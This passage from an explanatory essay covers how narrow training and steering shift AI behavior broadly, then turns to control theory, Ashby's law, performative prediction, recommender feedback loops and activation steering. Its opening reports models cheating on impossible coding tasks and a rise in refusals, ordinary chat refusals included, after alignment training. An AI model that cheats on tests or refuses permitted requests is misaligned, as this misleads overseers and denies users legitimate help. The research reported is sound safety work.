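That dataset was too varied to count as narrow. A second experiment, in which the 5% consisted only of health conversations, is closer to the insecure-code case. The model still beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, by an average of 11.3 points, with 14 significant improvements and one significant regression. On coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. On a test of general misalignment it gained only 3.7 points, which could be due to chance. A model trained without any health or science conversations also improved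 on health evaluations.

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested several other explanations. When they reused the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, compared with seven under the original reward. The reward was therefore responsible, not just the subject matter. The model trained with the original reward also scored at least as well as the baseline on tests of science, mathematics, coding and instruction following. It improved on 14 of the 16 evaluations that used data from real ChatGPT-style traffic, though by only 3.6 points on average, which suggests it hadn't just learned to recognize tests and behave well on them.

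Refusals explain a little more of the trained model's improvement. It refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and some of those refusals were probably right. Refusals in everyday chat remained rare but nearly doubled, from 1.5% to 2.7%, a side effect that users would notice. When the researchers compared only the cases that neither model refused, the trained model was still better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

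### Broad change without control of the whole

Together with the insecure-code results, this shows that small interventions can greatly change a learned system's aggregate behavior, sometimes for the better. But the operator has no way to choose the limits of the change.

The OpenAI team found the same thing in the structure of its evaluations. Before any training, they compared scores on many alignment evaluations across the company's models from o3 to GPT-5.5. The average correlation between two evaluations was 0.107. That is more than chance would produce, and Jagadeesh and colleagues take it as a sign that the evaluations share some underlying tendencies. It is also very weak. In the simplest model, the score of model $m$ on evaluation $j$ is a shared part plus a part specific to that evaluation:

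$$s_{mj}=c_m+e_{mj},\qquad \text{correlation}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(c)}{\mathrm{Var}(c)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

A correlation of 0.107 then means that the shared part accounts for about 11% of the differences between models on a typical evaluation. Training can raise $c$ and so lift most scores at once, which fits the 44 improvements. But knowing $c$ exactly would be little help in predicting how a model would compare with others on a new evaluation. The model's score on a new evaluation of the same general kind would probably improve too, with a chance of about five in six if the 53 are typical. That chance is high enough to help a developer decide what to try, but too low to support a promise that nothing will get worse.

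Strengthening one good trait doesn't always strengthen others. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) used prompts, examples and two kinds of training to strengthen 24 traits one at a time in three open models. On average, the other traits changed about a quarter as much as the target. Much of this change was undesirable. Fine-tuning for cooperation made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and fine-tuning for virtue ethics made them more spiteful. These runs used only 50 examples each, far fewer than OpenAI's training, and the researchers ran each combination once. They still show that strengthening a trait that sounds good can have bad side effects.

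Claude Opus 5.5 had only moderate success predicting the side effects of fine-tuning from descriptions of the traits, with a correlation of about 0.35 between its forecasts and the results. Results from running the same fine-tuning on other models were a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.71. For now, the best way to learn what an intervention will do is to try it on a similar system and observe the effects.

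Evans expects narrow good training to spread much as narrow bad training does, but thinks the two are not equally useful. Almost any departure from good behavior counts as misalignment, whereas developers want one specific form of good behavior, and they want it nearly always. With a billion users, a failure that affects one in a thousand reaches a million people. An average gain of nine points is weak evidence about failures that rare. A later section covers what tests can establish about them.

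Jagadeesh and colleagues describe their work as a promising direction, not a complete solution, and don't present their 15 traits as a definitive list. They also concede that evaluations which look unrelated to the training may depend on the same underlying honesty. To test whether the good behavior would survive an attack, they fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice. Its medical answers became nearly as bad as those of a comparison model, but its score on general misalignment fell by only 0.08, against 0.36 for the comparison model. However, the comparison model had not yet gone through any reinforcement learning, so the protection might come from reinforcement learning in general.

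If this durability does come from the beneficial traits, it would be valuable, because a developer could release a model with less fear that a customer's narrow dataset would corrupt it. The researchers point out that the same durability would be dangerous in a model with a bad character. A developer who discovered the problem late would have to correct it using methods that the earlier training had made less effective.

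## How many outputs a few inputs can control

Most of the boosts, steering vectors, rewards and fine-tuning sets described so far changed other behaviors along with their targets. Control theory, the mathematics of steering a system with a limited set of inputs, suggests one reason this is hard to avoid.

Suppose that an operator has two inputs, $u_1$ and $u_2$, and that two behaviors respond to them in almost the same way:

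$$y_1=u_1+u_2,\qquad y_2=u_1+0.9\,u_2$$

Let the effort be the sum of the squared inputs. The cheapest way to raise the first behavior by 1 is to set both inputs to 0.5, for an effort of 0.5. This also raises the second behavior by 0.95. To raise the first behavior by 1 and hold the second at zero, the operator has to set the inputs to −9 and 10, for an effort of 181. The two inputs now almost cancel, because only the small difference between 1 and 0.9 can separate the behaviors. Compromises cost less (the first behavior rises by 1 in every row):

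| Rise in second behavior | Inputs | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | −1 and 2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | −4 and 5 | 41 |
| 0 | −9 and 10 | 181 |

The operator can't set a third behavior, $y_3=u_1+0.5\,u_2$, separately, because it always equals five times the second behavior minus four times the first. The smaller inputs raise it by 0.75, while the inputs that hold the second behavior at zero lower it by 4. Removing the side effect on the second behavior makes the side effect on the third much larger, and an operator who measured only the first two would not know.

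### States, inputs and outputs

Real systems also change over time. The *state* of a system is a list of numbers that describes it at one moment, such as the population of each species in a food web. The *inputs* are the numbers that an operator can choose, and the *outputs* are the quantities that the operator cares about. In a linear system,

$$x(t+1)=A\,x(t)+B\,u(t),\qquad y(t)=C\,x(t)$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ the inputs and $y$ the outputs. The matrix $A$ determines how the parts of the state affect one another from one step to the next, $B$ determines where the inputs enter, and $C$ selects the outputs.

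A state is *reachable* if some sequence of inputs takes the system there from its starting state. A system is *controllable* if inputs can take it from any state to any other in finite time. If the system starts at zero and its state contains $n$ numbers, then after $n$ steps

$$x(n)=B\,u(n-1)+AB\,u(n-2)+\dots+A^{n-1}B\,u(0)$$

The inputs can therefore produce only combinations of the columns of $B$, $AB$ and so on up to $A^{n-1}B$. By Kalman's rank condition, the system is controllable if and only if $n$ of these columns are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others.

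*Target control* sets $p$ chosen outputs and leaves everything else free. *Structural Systems Theory* (2020) credits Gao and colleagues with introducing the problem for networks. The condition is weaker:

$$\mathrm{rank}\,[\,CB,\ CAB,\ \dots,\ CA^{n-1}B\,]=p$$

*Energy cost for target control of complex networks* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with four nodes and one input. Node 1 receives the input and exchanges signals with nodes 2, 3 and 4, and node 2 also acts on itself. At each step, a node's new value is the sum of the signals that reach it. Nodes 3 and 4 receive the same signal from node 1 and nothing else, so they always end up equal, whatever the input.

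The operator can still bring nodes 1, 2 and 3 to any three values in three steps. For example, if the nodes start at zero, successive inputs of 1, 0 and −3 bring node 2 to 1 and the others to zero. One input can set three outputs here because the operator chooses a new value for it at every step.

That kind of control has limits that matter for aggregate behavior. After the second step, nodes 2, 3 and 4 all have a value of 1, so the system passes through a state that the operator didn't want. The operator also can't always keep the three nodes at the values they reach, because the input can hold this network steady only when nodes 1, 3 and 4 are at zero.

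*Functional target controllability of networks* (2019) studies a stricter condition, that the outputs can be made to follow any chosen path over time. This takes at least as many inputs as outputs, because every output needs a new value at each step and each input supplies only one new number. An ordinary steering vector has a single strength that stays fixed while the model generates text. In a linear system, a constant input like this could set only one output to a chosen steady level, and that choice would determine the levels of the others.

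### What each extra target costs

The rank condition tests only whether control is possible. *On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks* (2014) notes that the rank is the same for almost all connection strengths in a given network, and argues for more quantitative measures. If the second behavior's response to $u_2$ were 0.999 instead of 0.9, the operator could still separate the two behaviors in principle, but the effort required would be about two million.

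Klickstein, Shirin and Sorrentino (2016), in *Energy Scaling of Targeted Optimal Control of Complex Networks*, calculated this cost for linear networks. They define energy as the sum of the squared inputs added up over time. The least energy that brings the targets to their chosen values is

$$E=\beta^{\top}\left(C\,W\,C^{\top}\right)^{-1}\beta$$

Here $\beta$ is the difference between the values that the operator wants and those that the targets would have reached without any input. The matrix $W$, called the controllability Gramian, measures how strongly the inputs can push the system in each direction in the time allowed, and $CWC^{\top}$ is the part of it that concerns the targets. In the example with two behaviors, the corresponding matrix is

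$$\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1.9\\ 1.9 & 1.81\end{pmatrix}$$

and the formula gives 181 for raising the first behavior by 1 with no change in the second. If the first behavior is the only target, the matrix shrinks to the single number 2, and the formula gives 0.5.

The energy also depends on the direction of the change. In the example, a change of length 1 takes as little as 0.26 if both behaviors rise together and as much as 381 if they move in opposite directions. The maximum energy for a change of this length is 1 divided by the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix, which measures how strongly the inputs can push in the hardest direction.

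Removing a target never raises this worst-case energy. Klickstein and colleagues prove this with a theorem about eigenvalues, but there is a simpler argument. The change that needs the most energy for the shorter list of targets can be extended to the longer list by requiring no change in the extra target. Any inputs that achieve the extended change also achieve the original one, so the worst case for the longer list needs at least as much energy.

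Klickstein and colleagues simulated many networks to measure how much less energy control takes when fewer nodes are targeted, from all of them down to a random tenth. On average, the worst-case energy grew approximately exponentially with the share of nodes targeted. If each additional tenth multiplied the energy by ten, for instance, targeting the whole network would take a billion times as much energy as targeting a tenth of it.

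The true rate depends mostly on the network's structure, and it varied by a factor of ten to twenty among the model networks. It was highest in sparse networks where a few nodes have most of the connections. Most of the simulations used inputs at about half of the nodes, so these results don't describe control with only a handful of inputs. Reducing the share to a fifth of the nodes roughly doubled the exponential rate.

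The simulations also needed software that kept typical errors between $10^{-100}$ and $10^{-200}$, because ordinary computer arithmetic would have made some controllable networks appear uncontrollable. No operator of a real system can choose inputs that precisely, so a network can pass the rank test and still be impossible to control in practice.

They also give an example with three nodes, where bringing all three to chosen values takes an energy of 382 and bringing just one to its value takes 66.3. Controlling one node takes less energy entirely because the final values of the other two are left unspecified. The system's dynamics determine those values, which could be far from what anyone would want. So being able to control one target with little energy doesn't show that the rest of the system has stayed where it was.

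### Distance from the input

The energy needed to control a set of targets can differ by orders of magnitude between sets of the same size. *Control Distance and Energy Scaling of Complex Networks* (Klickstein and Sorrentino, 2018) traces much of this variation to distance, the number of links on the shortest path from an input to a target. Along a chain, the energy needed to control one target from one input grows exponentially with the distance between them. In a random set of targets, the few farthest from any input account for most of the energy.

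Parallel paths reduce the energy needed to control a target. With five or more separate shortest paths, a target needs about as much energy as one that is a step closer on a chain. In several random networks and the Northern European power grid, the formula for a chain usually gave a good estimate of the highest energy at each distance, but most pairs of nodes needed only about a tenth as much.

Klickstein, Kafle and colleagues (2018) found in *Energy Scaling with Control Distance in Complex Networks* that the energy needed for control grew exponentially with the number of targets, even when all the targets were the same distance from a single input. The energy grew faster when the targets' own dynamics were more similar. The example with two behaviors has the same problem, since responses of 1 and 0.9 are hard to tell apart.

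### What the law of requisite variety proves

Another limit comes from counting responses instead of measuring energy. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), W. Ross Ashby describes a game between a source of disturbances, D, and a regulator, R. D picks a row of a table, then R sees the choice and picks a column. The outcome is the entry where the row and column meet. R's goal is to keep the outcomes as uniform as possible.

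Suppose that no outcome appears twice in the same column. With three columns, any one outcome can then appear in at most three rows. If the table has nine rows, R can't avoid having at least three different outcomes, however cleverly it plays. In general, $r$ rows and $c$ columns leave at least $r/c$ outcomes. If $V_D$, $V_R$ and $V_O$ are the logarithms of the numbers of disturbances, responses and outcomes, then

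$$V_O\ \ge\ V_D-V_R$$

This is the law of requisite variety. The Cybernetics Society quotes Ashby's best-known version, "only variety can destroy variety". According to the book, the law does not depend on experiment, because it is a statement about which tables are possible.

Popular versions of Ashby's law often drop the condition about repeated outcomes. Psych Safety's *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a summary of the book, states that a controller needs at least as many distinct responses as the situation has states. One of Ashby's tables is a counterexample, with five rows and outcomes that repeat within its columns. R can get the outcome *a* every time with two responses, because one produces *a* in four of the rows and the other produces it in the fifth.

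Ashby extended the law to cover such cases. If an outcome can appear up to $k$ times in a column, the bound falls by $\log k$:

$$V_O\ \ge\ V_D-V_R-\log k$$

Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this kind of reduction buffering, because it lessens the effect of disturbances without the regulator varying its response. With a thousand disturbances and ten responses, the original law requires at least 100 outcomes. If each outcome can appear 100 times in a column, that minimum falls to one.

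The law gives only the minimum variety needed for success, so a second misreading is to treat enough variety as a guarantee. In the same table, the outcome *c* never appears, so none of R's responses can produce it.

A small controller can sometimes regulate a large system. Later in the *Introduction*, Ashby argues that the difficulty usually comes from the variety of the disturbances rather than from size itself, and that this variety can be much smaller than it looks if the disturbances are related. For a regulator that can't increase its own capacity, finding such relationships may be the only way to succeed.

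Ashby also applied the law very loosely, estimating that Hitler's power to regulate Germany was equal to one man's, though he conceded that this claim would have to be tested. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, considers applications to institutions and nations "more art than science". Nobody has a complete table of disturbances, responses and outcomes for a country, so the inequality can't be calculated for one.

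The law is easier to apply to the tools that operators use on learned systems. If each prompt counts as a disturbance, a steering vector at a fixed strength is a single response to all of them, so it can make the outcomes more uniform only by pushing many prompts toward the same result. A filter does the same. TikTok's rule for accounts of people under 16, for example, gives every video from such an account the same outcome, which works because the operator is willing to accept that outcome for all of them. A single response would not work for a chatbot that should give every user a different and appropriate answer.

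### How much carries over to learned systems

The energy results assume a linear system whose connections are known. Language models and their users are not linear, and no platform operator knows all the ways its users influence one another, so whether the results apply to these systems has to be tested.

Evidence from biology is discouraging. In *Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks*, Jiang and Lai (2019) studied networks of plants and their pollinators that can suddenly collapse into mass extinction. In nonlinear simulations, they held the population of one pollinator species at a fixed level and measured how readily the whole network recovered. They then treated the same network as linear and calculated how often each species would appear in a smallest set of inputs that could fully control it.

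Species with many connections tended to do the most for recovery, while the linear theory tended to rank species with few connections higher. Across 43 such networks, the correlation between the two rankings was mostly negative, with only one large positive value. In a gene network from yeast, several genes belonged to more than 80% of the smallest input sets, but holding any single one of them active could not restore the network.

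This comparison is somewhat unfair to the linear theory. Recovering from a collapse is a different task from moving between any two states, and the linear version used artificial dynamics instead of approximating the real ones near an operating point. Engineers often use such approximations successfully, as Klickstein and colleagues point out. The study is better evidence against inferring an operator's options from a wiring diagram than against linear models in general.

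Nonlinearity can also help an operator. *Comment on "Controllability of Complex Networks with Nonlinear Dynamics"* (2011) rejects an earlier claim that one controller at any node can fully control a nonlinear network. But it notes that nonlinear systems can have several stable states, some of them desirable. A brief push could move the system into a different stable state, producing a large change that lasts without further effort. The operator could choose only among the stable states the system already has.

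Some of the theory also holds for nonlinear systems. Adding a requirement never lowers the least effort needed, because any inputs that meet the longer list also meet the shorter one. The law of requisite variety holds too, since its argument only requires counting entries in a table.

A weaker form of the limit on independent outputs holds for smooth nonlinear systems. For small changes in constant inputs, such a system is approximately linear, so $m$ inputs can move its outputs in at most $m$ independent directions. For larger changes, the outputs lie on a surface with at most $m$ dimensions, so most combinations of values for more than $m$ outputs cannot be reached exactly. But the surface can bend and pass close to many of them, so an operator who accepts some error may achieve more than the linear count suggests. Sampling the system's outputs can give an estimate of what is within reach.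 No similar general argument supports the exponential growth of energy, so it may not hold for a language model at all.

### Too few inputs or too little knowledge?

Inputs are scarce only with some tools. A steering vector has one adjustable strength, so its effects on the 67 behaviors that Ong and colleagues measured can't be adjusted separately. Fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B can adjust about four billion weights, while scoring those behaviors on 96 prompts gives only 6,432 numbers. For small changes, there would normally be a great many ways to adjust the weights that change one of those numbers and keep the other 6,431 the same.

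Experiments suggest that a model has room for more selective changes. With the penalty that Zhao and colleagues added, a model learned to mention goblins under the training prompt but rarely did so under others. The penalty could not have separated the model's answers so well if the model had too few adjustable weights to change them separately.

Lack of knowledge about how the system will respond is a more serious problem. In the example with two behaviors, if the operator believes the second behavior's response to $u_2$ is 0.9 but it is really 0.95, the smaller inputs raise that behavior by 0.975 instead of the expected 0.95. The inputs of −9 and 10, which were meant to hold it at zero, raise it by 0.5. The error is 20 times as large with these inputs because they rely on two large effects canceling.

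Large inputs make the problem worse in a nonlinear system, since they can push it far from the conditions in which the operator measured its responses. A developer can calculate how a small change in the weights would affect a model's behavior on any given prompt, if that behavior has a suitable numerical score. But these calculations cover only the prompts and behaviors someone thought to include. Holding those 6,431 numbers constant would not protect a behavior missing from the list, just as holding the second behavior at zero did not protect the third.

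A platform's operator has many inputs for controlling what people see, since it can in principle choose every item in every feed. It has few inputs for controlling anything else, and it affects attitudes and habits less directly. When Piccardi and colleagues removed most of the hostile posts from people's feeds, how warmly those people felt toward the other party changed only slightly. This resembles the finding that distant targets are harder to control, although any chain of weak influences would have the same effect.

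A platform's operator also has to estimate users' responses from experiments, most of which change the feeds of only a small share of users for a few weeks. Those estimates may be good enough to choose a change that helps on average, but canceling a side effect requires much more precise estimates that stay accurate while users adapt to the new feed.

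## How feedback changes the effect of an intervention

Some of an intervention's effects can feed back into the system and cause further changes. On X, users followed new accounts that the algorithm had shown them, which changed their later feeds. At OpenAI, reused training data may have passed a habit from one model to the next. This feedback can give a small intervention large long-term effects, and it makes those effects hard to predict.

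Suppose that an intervention adds one unit of effect in every period, and that a fraction $k$ of each period's total effect returns in the next:

$$e_{t+1}=k\,e_t+1$$

If $k$ is below 1, the effect settles where $e=ke+1$, which gives $e=1/(1-k)$. The loop therefore multiplies a sustained push by 2 when $k$ is 0.5 and by 10 when $k$ is 0.9. If $k$ is 1 or more, the effect grows without limit.

| Fraction returned, $k$ | Effect after 4 periods | After 12 periods | In the long run |
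|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.85 | 3.2 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| 0.9 | 3.4 | 7.2 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 3.7 | 9.2 | 20 |
| 1 | 4 | 12 | no limit |

If an operator knows only that $k$ is between 0.85 and 0.95, the long-run effect could be anywhere from about 7 to 20. The same uncertainty around 0.5 hardly matters, because the effect stays between 1.8 and 2.2. A short experiment doesn't help much when the feedback is strong. After four periods, the effects for 0.85 and 0.95 differ by only half a unit, which ordinary noise could hide.

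Real feedback is also less regular than this. In the sleep reminder experiment, the rise in night use halved within a week of the campaign and then faded much more slowly, so no single $k$ fits it.

### When a model changes its own training data

A prediction is *performative* if it affects the outcome it is about. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two examples. A recommender that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service that predicts a road will be quiet sends drivers there, and the road fills up.

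Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, introduced a mathematical framework for this. A model with parameters $\theta$ produces, once in use, a distribution of data $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. Retraining then chooses the parameters that minimize the prediction error $\ell$ on the data the previous model produced:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

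Their first example is a biased coin, but it works just as well with videos. Half of the users are fans of a topic and half are not. The model predicts that a fan will watch a video with probability $0.5+\theta$, and because the prediction affects how prominently the video appears, the true probability is $0.5+\mu+\varepsilon\theta$. For everyone else, both probabilities are as far below 0.5 as the fans' are above it. Retraining matches the prediction to the data, so

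$$\theta_{t+1}=\mu+\varepsilon\,\theta_t$$

This is the earlier loop, with $\varepsilon$ in place of $k$ and a push of $\mu$. If $\varepsilon$ and $\mu$ are both 0.2 and $\theta$ starts at zero, successive models have $\theta$ equal to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, approaching 0.25. At 0.25, the model correctly predicts that fans will watch 75% of the time.

For more general models, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single point from any start if

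$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

$\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the parameters move by one unit. $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the error changes as the data or the parameters change, and $\gamma$ is the least curvature the error can have as the parameters vary. Each round of retraining shrinks the distance to the resting point to at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ times its previous value, so this ratio corresponds to $k$. The same condition appears in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026), which also covers several models that affect one another's data.

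Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. Suppose drivers fill a road whenever the forecast of congestion is below one half and avoid it otherwise. A forecast of 0 fills the road, so the retrained forecast is 1. That forecast empties the road, and the next retraining returns the forecast to 0.

These theorems rest on strict assumptions. The error of a large neural network doesn't curve upward everywhere as its weights vary, so we can't use the condition to show that a real recommender will settle. Perdomo and colleagues also ran simulations with real credit records, but a formula determined how loan applicants responded to the model.

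### A settled model can be a bad one

Once retraining has settled, the current data give no reason to change the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. A different model might still do better on the data it would itself produce.

In the video example, setting $\theta$ to $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$, or 0.33, gives the lowest average error. This model predicts that fans will watch 83% of the time, when they actually watch 77%, yet its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the settled model. The exaggerated prediction changes what fans do and makes their behavior easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to *learning*, and warn that a platform can use it to push consumption toward whatever suits its objective. A model with lower error is therefore not necessarily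 better for users.

The settled model can even be the worst one available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves this with an example that has a simple one-parameter version. Let the error be $\theta^2/2-z\theta$, and let the data respond to the model so that $z=k\theta$. For any fixed $z$, the best choice of $\theta$ is $z$ itself. Each retraining therefore multiplies $\theta$ by $k$, and $\theta$ approaches zero if $k$ is below 1. But a model's error on its own data is

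$$\frac{\theta^2}{2}-k\theta^2=\left(\frac12-k\right)\theta^2$$

With $k = 0.8$, this is $-0.3\,\theta^2$, which is highest at $\theta = 0$. Retraining reliably leads to that model, which performs worse than every other. The same happens for any $k$ between 0.5 and 1.

Weak feedback is safer. Perdomo and colleagues show that, under an additional condition on the error, the distance between a settled model and the best one is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$. An operator would need to estimate the strength of the feedback to know which case applies, because a system can stop changing whether the feedback is weak or strong.

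### Recommenders and drifting tastes

Researchers have built similar models of how recommenders and their users change each other. In a model Facebook presented at a 2021 conference, a user's tastes drift slightly toward recommended items the user likes and away from those the user dislikes. Even mild drift provably keeps those tastes from settling unless something intervenes. In simulations with synthetic and real data sets, users became nearly certain to like the kinds of items they had slightly favored at first. This *preference amplification* was stronger when the recommender stuck more closely to its highest-scoring items.

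Facebook also ran an experiment on a large video recommender, demoting videos with borderline nudity for users who had consistently seen a lot of them. Those users then saw less of this content, and overall engagement rose by 2%. Unlike the theorem and the simulations, this result comes from real users. It shows that a narrow demotion can also raise overall engagement, but not that the users' tastes had drifted.

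De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, illustrate amplification with a simpler model. A user's opinion $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and each recommendation $r$ moves it part of the way:

$$x_{t+1}=(1-\alpha)\,x_t+\alpha\,r_t$$

To maximize engagement, the recommender shows content at 1 to anyone above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, two users whose opinions start at 0.51 and 0.49 reach 0.83 and 0.17 after ten recommendations. Users on the same side of 0.5 grow more alike, so the loop is stable on each side. But an error of 0.02 in measuring someone's initial opinion could lead to a forecast at the wrong extreme.

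Random recommendations weaken the effect. If a fifth of the content is random, a user on the high side is drawn on average toward 0.9 instead of 1. This keeps opinions away from the extremes but can still leave two groups far apart. In the paper's simulations, more random content reduced both polarization and engagement. Engagement fell because the model assumes that people engage only with content they agree with, which De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification.

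The model has no estimate of $\alpha$ from real people. The experiments that reranked real feeds shifted attitudes by only a few hundredths of a standard deviation, so opinions are probably much harder to move than in these examples, at least over a few months.

Feedback can also change who uses a platform. In another of their examples, 495 of 1,000 users belong to Group 1 and 505 to Group 2. In each round, the platform finds something to recommend to 40% of Group 1 and 50% of Group 2. Everyone else leaves, and new users replace them in proportion to the current membership. On average, Group 1 shrinks from 49.5% of users to about 26% after ten rounds and 11% after twenty, while the share of all users who receive a recommendation rises from 45% to 49%. An operator who tracked only that second number would see steady improvement and miss the decline of Group 1.

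### Individual change that surveys miss

An average can also stay the same while individuals change a great deal. Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, show how, using a model in which a user's next opinion depends on the original opinion $x_0$, the current one and the recommendation $u$:

$$x_{t+1}=\alpha x_0+\beta x_t+(1-\alpha-\beta)\,u_t$$

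Suppose the recommender chooses one position $u$ at random for each user and repeats it forever. The user's opinion then settles at a weighted average, $w x_0+(1-w)u$, where $x_0$ is the user's original opinion and $w=\alpha/(1-\beta)$ measures how firmly the user holds it.

If $w$ is zero, all users end up where the recommender placed them. If the recommendations also have the same bell-shaped distribution as the original opinions, surveys taken before and after would produce identical charts, even though the typical user had moved by about 1.4 standard deviations. The charts would match because users who moved left and users who moved right took each other's places.

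The population's distribution of opinions changes somewhat if people keep some of their original views. With $w$ at one third, the spread of opinions shrinks by about 25%, while the typical individual still moves by 0.94 standard deviations. Simulations in which recommendations changed more often gave a similar result when $\alpha$ was small, but the contrast between population and individual change faded as $\alpha$ grew.

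This result comes from a model, and few people would adopt a randomly chosen opinion just because a feed kept showing it to them. It is useful mainly as a warning about measurement. A randomized experiment that compared only the two groups' average opinions would miss the changes, because shifts in opposite directions would cancel out. Surveying the same people repeatedly would reveal them.

### The waterbed effect

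Feedback can also work in an operator's favor, if the operator measures errors and corrects them. But correction has limits of its own. Suppose that a platform measures each week how far some quantity is from its target, then subtracts half of that deviation the following week. If $d_t$ is the outside disturbance in week $t$, the deviation is

$$y_t=d_t-0.5\,y_{t-1}$$

This is the one-line loop with a $k$ of −0.5. A constant disturbance of 1 now causes a deviation of 0.67, but a disturbance that alternates between 1 and −1 causes deviations of 2 and −2, because every correction arrives a week late and adds to the new disturbance. Subtracting 80% of the deviation instead of 50% would reduce the deviation under the constant disturbance to 0.56 but increase the deviations under the alternating one to 5 and −5.

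Control engineers describe this trade-off with the sensitivity $S(\omega)$, the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance of frequency $\omega$. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, derive the rule for systems that run in steps:

$$\int_0^{2\pi}\ln|S(\omega)|\,d\omega=0$$

Bode's sensitivity integral describes a limit on what feedback can do. It applies if the loop is linear, doesn't change over time, is stable both with and without the feedback, and bases each correction only on earlier measurements. Sensitivity is the factor by which feedback scales a disturbance at a given frequency. Its logarithm is negative where feedback suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, and the integral of that logarithm over all frequencies is zero. Suppressing disturbances at some frequencies therefore amplifies them at others, which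 engineers call the *waterbed effect*.

The balance is worse for a system that is unstable without correction. In one of the paper's examples, a magnetic levitation system, a disturbance would grow by a factor of 1.22 per step if left alone. Any linear controller that stabilizes this system must multiply disturbances by a geometric mean of at least 1.22 over all frequencies.

Stein (2003), published from the 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable*, compares the engineer to a ditch digger who can move dirt but never get rid of it. Stein uses this limit to explain why a short stick is harder to balance on a hand than a long one. A short stick falls faster, and a person can correct movements only up to about two cycles per second. Disturbances become much harder to control when the stick is shorter than about a foot and a half.

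Even in engineering, the exact balance between suppression and amplification depends on the conditions. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral* (Frazzoli, 2011) states the rule for continuous time and includes a case in which the loop's response weakens relatively slowly as frequency rises, and suppression outweighs amplification. Stein objects to relying on such high-frequency behavior because real equipment responds predictably only up to a limited frequency.

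For learned systems, the waterbed effect is only an analogy. The rule concerns disturbances at different frequencies, whereas a steering vector's side effects are changes in different behaviors. Emami-Naeini and de Roover prove a version for several outputs, in which suppressing disturbances to one output can be balanced by amplifying them in another. But this version also requires a linear loop that stays the same, while users adapt and companies retrain their models. The mathematics doesn't show that side effects have a fixed total. For instance, the penalty that mostly confined goblins to one prompt reduced a side effect without an equal and opposite one appearing elsewhere.

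The problem of late corrections is more general because it doesn't depend on the exact balance. A platform that adjusts this month's ranking in response to last month's complaints may amplify short-lived changes.

### Correcting errors without an exact model

Despite these limits, feedback is one of the best ways to make up for what an operator doesn't know. Suppose an operator wants to raise some measure by 10 and believes each unit of boost raises it by 1, when the true figure is 0.7. A fixed boost of 10 stays 3 short of the target. If the operator instead checks the result each week and adds the remaining shortfall to the boost, the total increase goes from 7 to 9.1, 9.73 and then 9.92, even if the operator never learns the true figure.

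The same procedure works if the true figure is anywhere between 0 and 2. Above 2, each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to fix, so the measure swings further from its target each time. The operator therefore needs to know the direction of the effect and its rough size, but not its exact value. Lund University's *Stability, Robustness, Sensitivity Function* notes that simple controllers often perform reliably in practice even though models of the systems they control are rarely accurate.

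De Pasquale and colleagues describe a ranking rule that uses feedback. The platform sets a target for how much exposure each group of items should receive over a period such as a day. Whenever a group falls behind schedule, its items get a boost proportional to the shortfall. If a group should have had 500 views by noon but has had only 300, the boost depends on the missing 200 and shrinks as the group catches up. The operator doesn't have to predict how many views a given boost will produce.

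A feedback rule can secure only what the platform measures. In a simulated example with three creators, one makes niche content that a small group loves, and another makes content that nobody much wants. Guaranteeing every creator a minimum level of exposure keeps the first from leaving, but also forces the platform to promote the second. Basing each creator's minimum on how relevant their content is to users avoids this problem. The feedback works as intended in both cases, so whether the result is good depends on the choice of target.

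Another approach is to correct for the recommender's influence on its own data. People are more likely to rate items that the system has shown them, so past recommendations distort the data about what they like. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) offers a correction that provably removes this loop within its model. The model assumes that users' true preferences stay fixed, so the proof doesn't cover tastes that the recommendations have changed.

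### Activation steering with feedback

Ordinary activation steering adds the same vector no matter how strongly the model already shows the behavior. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that such constant interventions often make robots worse at their tasks, because the strength doesn't adjust as the robot's surroundings change. The paper's method repeatedly compares a quantity, such as height, with a desired value and adjusts the steering to reduce the difference.

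For language models, *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) borrowed a standard type of industrial controller. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, argue that this method is effectively still open-loop, because it computes its corrections in advance. Their own method, A-LQR, measures the activations $z_\ell$ at each layer while the model runs. It projects them onto a direction $v_\ell$ for the target behavior, compares the result with a desired value $b_\ell$, and adds

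$$u_\ell=(b_\ell-v_\ell\cdot z_\ell)\,K_\ell v_\ell$$

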